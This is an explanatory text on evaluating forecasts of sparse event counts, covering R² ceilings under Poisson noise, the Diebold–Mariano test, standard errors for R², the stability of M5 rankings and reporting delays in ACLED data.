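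The WMO requires forecasters to cross-validate such corrections by leaving out one or more years, repeating every step of the calculation on the rest, and scoring a year they left out. This allows data from later years to be used in correcting forecasts for earlier ones. For weekly counts, whose level may drift, fitting the correction only on earlier weeks is closer to what a forecaster can do in practice.

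A bias correction based only on past weeks can still make a forecast worse when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster always predicts 1.5 events and corrects its bias after the first six of the twelve weeks. Those weeks averaged 0.5 events, so the forecast appears to be one event too high, and the forecaster lowers it to 0.5. The last six weeks average 2.5 events. Measured against the mean of those last six weeks, the corrected forecast has an R² of −0.35, compared with −0.09 for the original forecast and −0.19 if the forecaster had removed only half of the apparent bias.

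## How far chance decides the scores

Even with its bias and spread corrected, a forecaster may have a low R², because part of every count is chance that no forecaster can predict. A single week that is unusual by chance can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. Both effects are largest when counts are sparse.

### The highest R² that counts allow

Suppose the rate λ changes from week to week and, given the rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the average rate is μ, the variance of the counts has two parts:

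Var(Y) = Var(λ) + μ

The first part comes from changes in the rate, which a forecaster might foresee. The second is the average Poisson variance, which remains even for someone who knows every week's rate. That person's expected squared error is μ, so over a long period the highest possible R² is

highest R² = Var(λ) / (Var(λ) + μ)

| Average rate | Standard deviation of the rate | Variance of the counts | Highest R² |
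|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 120 | 0.83 |

The last two rows differ only in the size of the counts. In both, the rate varies by half its average and the forecaster knows the rate perfectly. An R² of 0.3 would be close to the best possible for the series averaging 2 events a week, but poor for the one averaging 20.

Over a short test period, even a perfect forecast of a steady rate has an R² below 0, because the test mean has the lowest squared error of any constant forecast. Over n weeks, forecasting the true rate μ instead of the test mean ȳ increases the summed squared error by n(ȳ − μ)². On average, this increase equals the variance of one week's count, while the test mean's own summed squared error is n − 1 times that variance. The perfect forecast's R² is therefore typically around −1/(n − 1), which is −0.09 for twelve weeks and −0.02 for a year.

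Chance also limits correlation. *RiboUnmix* (2026), a study of counts from experiments on how cells make proteins, derives the same kind of limit on R² and notes that the highest possible correlation is the square root of that limit. The highest possible R² here is 0.33, so no forecaster can expect a correlation above 0.58.

Road-safety researchers have worked with this limit for decades. *Measuring the contribution of randomness, exposure, weather and daylight* (1995) analysed monthly accident counts for the counties of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Randomness alone accounted for most of the variation in the smaller counts, such as fatal accidents per county per month. Randomness and traffic volume together accounted for 80% to 90% of the variation in the datasets. In *Disaggregate accident frequency and risk modelling*, Fridstrøm (2015) attributes much of the variation in accident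 counts to "sheer and unexplainable randomness". Fridstrøm sees an advantage in this, because analysts who know that counts are Poisson can calculate the best obtainable fit and compare their model with it.

*Assessing Individual Unexplained Variation in Non-Life Insurance* proposes a measure for insurers based on the same idea. It leaves the noise out of the denominator, which gives the share of the real differences between policies that a model explains. The equivalent for weekly counts is R² divided by its ceiling. A forecaster with an R² of 0.20 on a series whose ceiling is 0.33 has explained about 60% of the variation that any forecaster could.

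Adding weeks together raises the highest possible R² if the rate changes slowly. Suppose that in the series with an average rate of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, each rate lasts for four weeks. The four-week rate then has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so the highest possible R² for the four-week totals is 16/24 = 0.67. A planner who can work with monthly totals may therefore see a much better R² from the same knowledge.

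### A rough estimate, and why bursts make it too hopeful

Nobody observes the rates themselves, but the limit can be estimated without them. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) gives the general rule for any data with measurable noise, which is one minus the average noise variance divided by the total variance. For Poisson counts the noise variance is the mean, so

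highest R² ≈ 1 − mean / variance

This gives 0.79 for the twelve weeks and 0.80 for the Quebec emergency calls, whose variance is 5.10 times their mean.

The estimate is too high when events come in bursts. Suppose outbreaks occur independently at a steady rate of 0.3 per week, and each one brings exactly five cases. The mean is then 1.5 cases per week and the variance is 0.3 × 5² = 7.5, both close to the figures for the twelve weeks. The rough estimate is 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.80. But the true limit is 0, because the outbreak rate never changes and every coming week has the same expected count.

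The formula attributes all variance above the mean to predictable changes in the rate. Some of it may instead come from unpredictable clusters, such as the cases from one contaminated meal. The mean and variance alone can't separate the two. Knowing the typical cluster size helps, because if every cluster has c events, the noise variance is c times the mean.

In a short record, a single week can also change the estimate considerably. Leaving out the week of nine events lowers it from 0.79 to 0.62, because the remaining eleven weeks have a mean of 0.82 and a variance of 2.15.

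### A nearly flat forecast of AI incidents

Even a skilled forecast could explain little of the variance in the monthly series of self-driving car incidents from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The series has a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, which puts the rough limit on R² at 0.17.

The researchers tried several ARIMA models and chose one with a moving-average term of −0.954. Written out, that model is a running average:

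new forecast = 0.954 × old forecast + 0.046 × latest count

The latest month gets less than 5% of the weight, and a month's weight takes about 15 months to halve, so the forecast is close to a flat average of the past few years. The last month in the data, February 2025, had four incidents, as many as any month in the record. By the formula, those four incidents raised the forecast only from about 0.65 to 0.8, and the model gives 0.8 for each of the next twelve months.

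The variance of the model's errors is 0.75, the same as the variance of the counts. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers adjusted recent counts for late reports before fitting the model, but it suggests that the model explains almost none of the month-to-month variation. In a second model in the paper, the rate grows by 44% roughly every three years. Even if that trend is right, it accounts for only about 7% of the variance, so an R² of 0.05 would be a good result on this series.

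### Right about the direction, with an R² near zero

Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows how small R² can be for a forecaster who often correctly predicts whether a financial price will rise or fall. The forecaster also predicts the size of the change, and the baseline is a forecast of no change.

Let p be the probability of getting the direction right, and suppose that this doesn't depend on how large the move turns out to be. Write z for the move in units of its expected volatility. A move of average size goes the forecaster's way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p, so the forecast with the lowest squared error has size (2p − 1) × E|z|. The R² of such a forecast is its mean square divided by that of the moves:

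R² = κ × (2p − 1)², where κ = (E|z|)² / E(z²)

For normally distributed moves, κ is 2/π, or about 0.64. Zhang's estimate for the Dow Jones index is lower, at 0.48, because stock returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

| Direction right | R², normal moves | R², with κ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 60% | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.48 |

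Zhang cites a review that puts the usual accuracy of financial forecasts between 55% and 60%. The corresponding R² is so close to zero that sampling noise can easily make it negative. If moves are normally distributed and a forecaster is right 55% of the time, the standard error of R² over n periods is about 0.16/√n. Over 52 weeks that is 0.022, more than three times the expected R² of 0.006, so the measured R² would be negative in almost four years out of ten. It would take about 2,500 weeks, or 48 years, for the expected R² to be two standard errors above zero.

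That calculation assumes a perfectly scaled forecast. Zhang also simulated forecasts with a fixed, suboptimal scale, and these produced most of the negative values at modest accuracy.

The table doesn't apply directly to sparse counts. In the twelve weeks, nine counts are below the mean of 1.5, so someone who always said "below average" would be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the coming week. The formula would convert that 75% to an R² of 0.16. The formula works for price changes because rises and falls are about equally common and equally large.

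### Comparing forecasters week by week

How much evidence do twelve weeks give that one forecaster is better than another? The natural approach is to subtract one forecaster's loss from the other's in each week, then see whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error. This is the comparison of always 0 with always 2, where a positive difference favours always 2:

| Outcome | Number of weeks | Difference in squared error | Difference in absolute error |
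|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −4 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 32 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.0 | −0.67 |
| Standard error | | 3.2 | 0.51 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the weekly differences divided by √12. "Always 2" is ahead by 0.6 standard errors on squared error, and "always 0" is ahead by 1.3 on absolute error. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they call a difference significant, so the twelve weeks don't show which forecast is better on either measure.

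If the average difference and the spread stayed the same, the squared-error comparison would need about 124 weeks to reach two standard errors, and the absolute-error comparison about 29. The squared-error comparison needs more weeks because most of its spread comes from the two busy weeks.

Always 0 has an MSE of 9.33, with a standard error of 6.8, and always 2 has an MSE of 7.33, with a standard error of 3.8. Treating these as independent gives the difference a standard error of 7.8. Subtracting the squared errors week by week gives a standard error less than half as large, because both forecasters have large errors in the same busy weeks. Published tables that list only each forecaster's RMSE therefore don't give readers enough information to judge the gap between them.

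The "Always 2" forecast has the lower squared error whenever the average count is above 1. The average over the twelve weeks is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true rate could well be below 1.

Scoring whole distributions can separate forecasters sooner. The negative binomial forecast, whose variance came from the same twelve weeks, beat the Poisson forecast by 0.85 on the logarithmic score, which is 1.7 times the standard error of 0.49.

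### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard version of this comparison is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. If d̄ is the average difference in loss over n weeks, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

V is the long-run variance of the differences. If the weekly differences are independent, V is their ordinary variance, and the test is close to the calculation above. A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

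Often they aren't independent. If one forecaster is too high for a whole summer, its losses are large for many weeks in a row, and those weeks supply less evidence than the same number of separate ones. The test therefore adds the covariances between weeks:

V = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart, and the weights w shrink as k grows. Positive autocorrelation, typical in economic data, increases V and pulls the statistic towards zero (*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, 2026). Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive weeks and 0.25 between weeks two apart, halving with each further week. V is then three times the ordinary variance, and 52 weeks give about as much evidence as 17 independent weeks.

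Forecasting several weeks ahead is enough to make the errors autocorrelated. A forecast made four weeks in advance can't account for events in those four weeks, so a sudden rise affects several successive forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats Diebold and Mariano's observation that the errors of ideal forecasts made k weeks ahead depend on each other only up to k − 1 weeks apart. Many researchers therefore include covariances up to that lag.

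*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with a traditional model of inflation, does this and adds a correction for small samples by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. The correction multiplies the statistic for forecasts h periods ahead by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

*Forecasting in the Fog* uses the small-sample correction even with more than 200 observations. For one-week-ahead forecasts over twelve weeks, the correction factor is 0.96, which barely changes the test statistic. For four-week-ahead forecasts it is 0.71, so a statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.8 and is no longer significant.

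These corrections have limits. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that the test can be seriously misleading when the differences are strongly autocorrelated, because it may find a difference in accuracy that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The risk is greatest when the benchmark is a naive forecast with long runs of similar errors, which an outdated training mean could produce for weekly counts.

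### When the decisive weeks are missing

The test also needs enough of the weeks that decide the comparison. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies forecasts of extreme values, such as a range that should contain 99% of outcomes. When an outcome falls inside both forecasters' ranges, the narrower range scores better by an amount known in advance. Only outcomes outside a range can show that it was too narrow. With few or no such outcomes, the score differences hardly vary, so the estimated standard error is tiny and the test result favors the narrower range as significantly better, whether or not it is.

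Coelho checked this on forecasts of losses for seven stock indices, using windows of 250 days. The remaining days contradicted the test 18.4% of the time when it significantly favoured the less cautious of two models, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one. The usual small-sample corrections didn't remove the problem, but a version of the test based on resampling the data largely did.

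Coelho's results concern ranges and quantiles, but squared error on rare outbreaks can fail in the same way. Suppose a district has a 40-case outbreak in one week out of 50 on average, and no other cases. Always forecasting the mean, 0.8 cases per week, has a lower expected squared error than always forecasting 0. Over a 26-week evaluation, the chance of seeing no outbreak is 59%. If none occurs, the zero forecast's squared error is lower by exactly 0.64 every week, so the standard error of the difference is zero and the test gives overwhelming evidence for the worse forecast.

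A reader can guard against this by counting the weeks that favoured each forecast. Three of the twelve weeks favoured always 2 on squared error, but the weeks with 5 and 9 events supplied 48 of the 52 points in its favour, so the effective sample is about two weeks.

### A standard error for R²

Hawinkel and colleagues complain that researchers usually report R² on new data as a single number, with no indication of its uncertainty. Their standard error combines three quantities: the uncertainty of the model's MSE, the uncertainty of the baseline's MSE, and the correlation between the two. That correlation is usually positive, because the same outcomes enter both, and it reduces the uncertainty of their ratio. If the relative standard errors of the two MSEs are u and v and their correlation is ρ, then

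SE(R²) ≈ (1 − R²) × √(u² + v² − 2ρuv)

The method was tested on simulated data with normal errors. With one predictor and 20 to 100 observations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true R² close to 95% of the time, and the standard errors tended to be slightly too large. Intervals based on resampling alone were too narrow in some settings. With 1,000 predictors, the intervals were much wider for the same number of observations.

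Another method in the simulations was to calculate R² separately on each held-out part of the data, against that part's own mean, and average the results. This gave values that were far too low in small samples, and some of the bias remained even with 100 observations. Averaging R² over many short test periods should produce the same downward bias.

Their real examples have about as many observations as a year of weekly counts. They predicted ten traits of 62 rapeseed and 60 maize plants from gene activity:

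| Trait | R² | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed, width of leaf 8 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Rapeseed, number of seeds | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
| Maize, length of husk leaf | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.27 to 0.87 |
| Rapeseed, number of leaves | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.30 to 0.67 |

Only three of the ten traits had an R² significantly above zero. With this standard error, even an R² of 0.30 is compatible with a model that predicts worse than the mean.

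The uncertainty is likely to be greater for sparse counts. The method assumes a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)) for the baseline's MSE, which is right for normal data and gives 43% for twelve observations. The figure for these twelve weeks is closer to 60% because one week had nine events. *Asymptotic confidence interval for R2 in multiple linear regression* (2024) gives a related example, a Poisson count with an average rate of 2, for which even the true rates give an R² of only 13/37, or 0.35. An interval that relies on normality contained that value about 86% of the time. An interval that doesn't rely on normality contained it more than 94% of the time, but needed 600 observations.

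With a separate test period, the weekly errors are enough for a rough standard error. Always forecasting 2 has an R² of 0.09 against the training mean of 2.5. To find its standard error:

1. For each week, subtract the forecaster's squared error from the baseline's.
2. From that, subtract R² times the baseline's squared error.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the results by √n, then by the baseline's MSE.

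For the twelve weeks, this gives a standard error of 0.13. The R² is less than one standard error above zero, so always forecasting 2 may have beaten the training mean by chance. If consecutive weeks are correlated, step 3 needs the same correction as the Diebold–Mariano test.

### How stable the M5 rankings were

In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) tested whether having thousands of series protects a competition from these problems. They ranked the leading teams twice, on different parts of the data, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

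They first split the 30,490 series for single products in single stores into random halves, and repeated this 76 times. On the competition's official score, the rankings of the top five teams had an average correlation of just 0.29 between halves. They then compared the first 14 days of the test with the last 14. These are the results for the top 50 teams:

| Sales scored | Between halves of the series | Between the first and last 14 days |
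|---|---|---|
| All levels together (official score) | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Total sales of all stores | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Single products in single stores | 0.93 | 0.74 |

A team's rank on the official score in the first two weeks was no useful guide to its rank in the next two. Ranks based on single products were much steadier, because chance errors largely cancel over 30,490 series. The official score gave each of twelve levels of aggregation the same weight, so the single series for total sales counted for a twelfth of the score, and its 28 daily errors could outweigh the errors on thousands of products.

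Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that fine distinctions between M5 teams are unreliable, but that broad findings, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, probably hold. Their test may exaggerate the instability a little. The leading teams had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them, and the last 14 days were harder to forecast because they were further ahead.

A stable ranking can still be useless. The most stable measure for single products was a percentage error called SMAPE, with a correlation of 1.00 between halves. But Hewamalage and colleagues found that the multiplier that would have most improved each team's SMAPE was zero, which turns every forecast into zero.

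### Outcomes that change after scoring

Many event counts rise for months as late reports arrive, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED, a widely used database of political violence and protest, every week for almost a year and recorded when each African event first appeared. For the week of 17 June 2024, the database had 445 events on 30 June and 870 in December.

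Suppose one forecaster had predicted 500 events for that week and another 850. Measured against the count available on 30 June, the first would have been off by 55 and the second by 405. Against the December count, the errors would have been 370 and 20. Scoring too early favours low forecasts, and no test on the weekly differences would reveal this, because the counts for all recent weeks are too low.

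More than half of the events entered the database within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100. Some of the longest delays came from old events being added in bulk. Razakason and colleagues also found that protests, events with many deaths and events in democracies appeared sooner. In Cameroon, events were most likely to appear after about 13 weeks, whereas in Sudan many appeared in the first five. A forecaster's apparent accuracy in two countries may therefore differ only because one country's reports arrive faster.

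The delays affect forecasts as well as scores. If a model treats the latest counts as complete, its data will show a fall in violence at the end of every series, and it may project that fall forward. Epidemiologists deal with this by nowcasting, which means estimating the final count for recent weeks from the usual pattern of delays. The AI incident researchers did the same for the last six months of their series, in which the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days.

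The simplest remedy when scoring is to wait. A forecaster of African conflict events could score every week after the same 20-week delay and state the date of the download. Anyone who can't wait that long could score the forecasts against the first published count, provided the forecasters knew in advance that this was their target.
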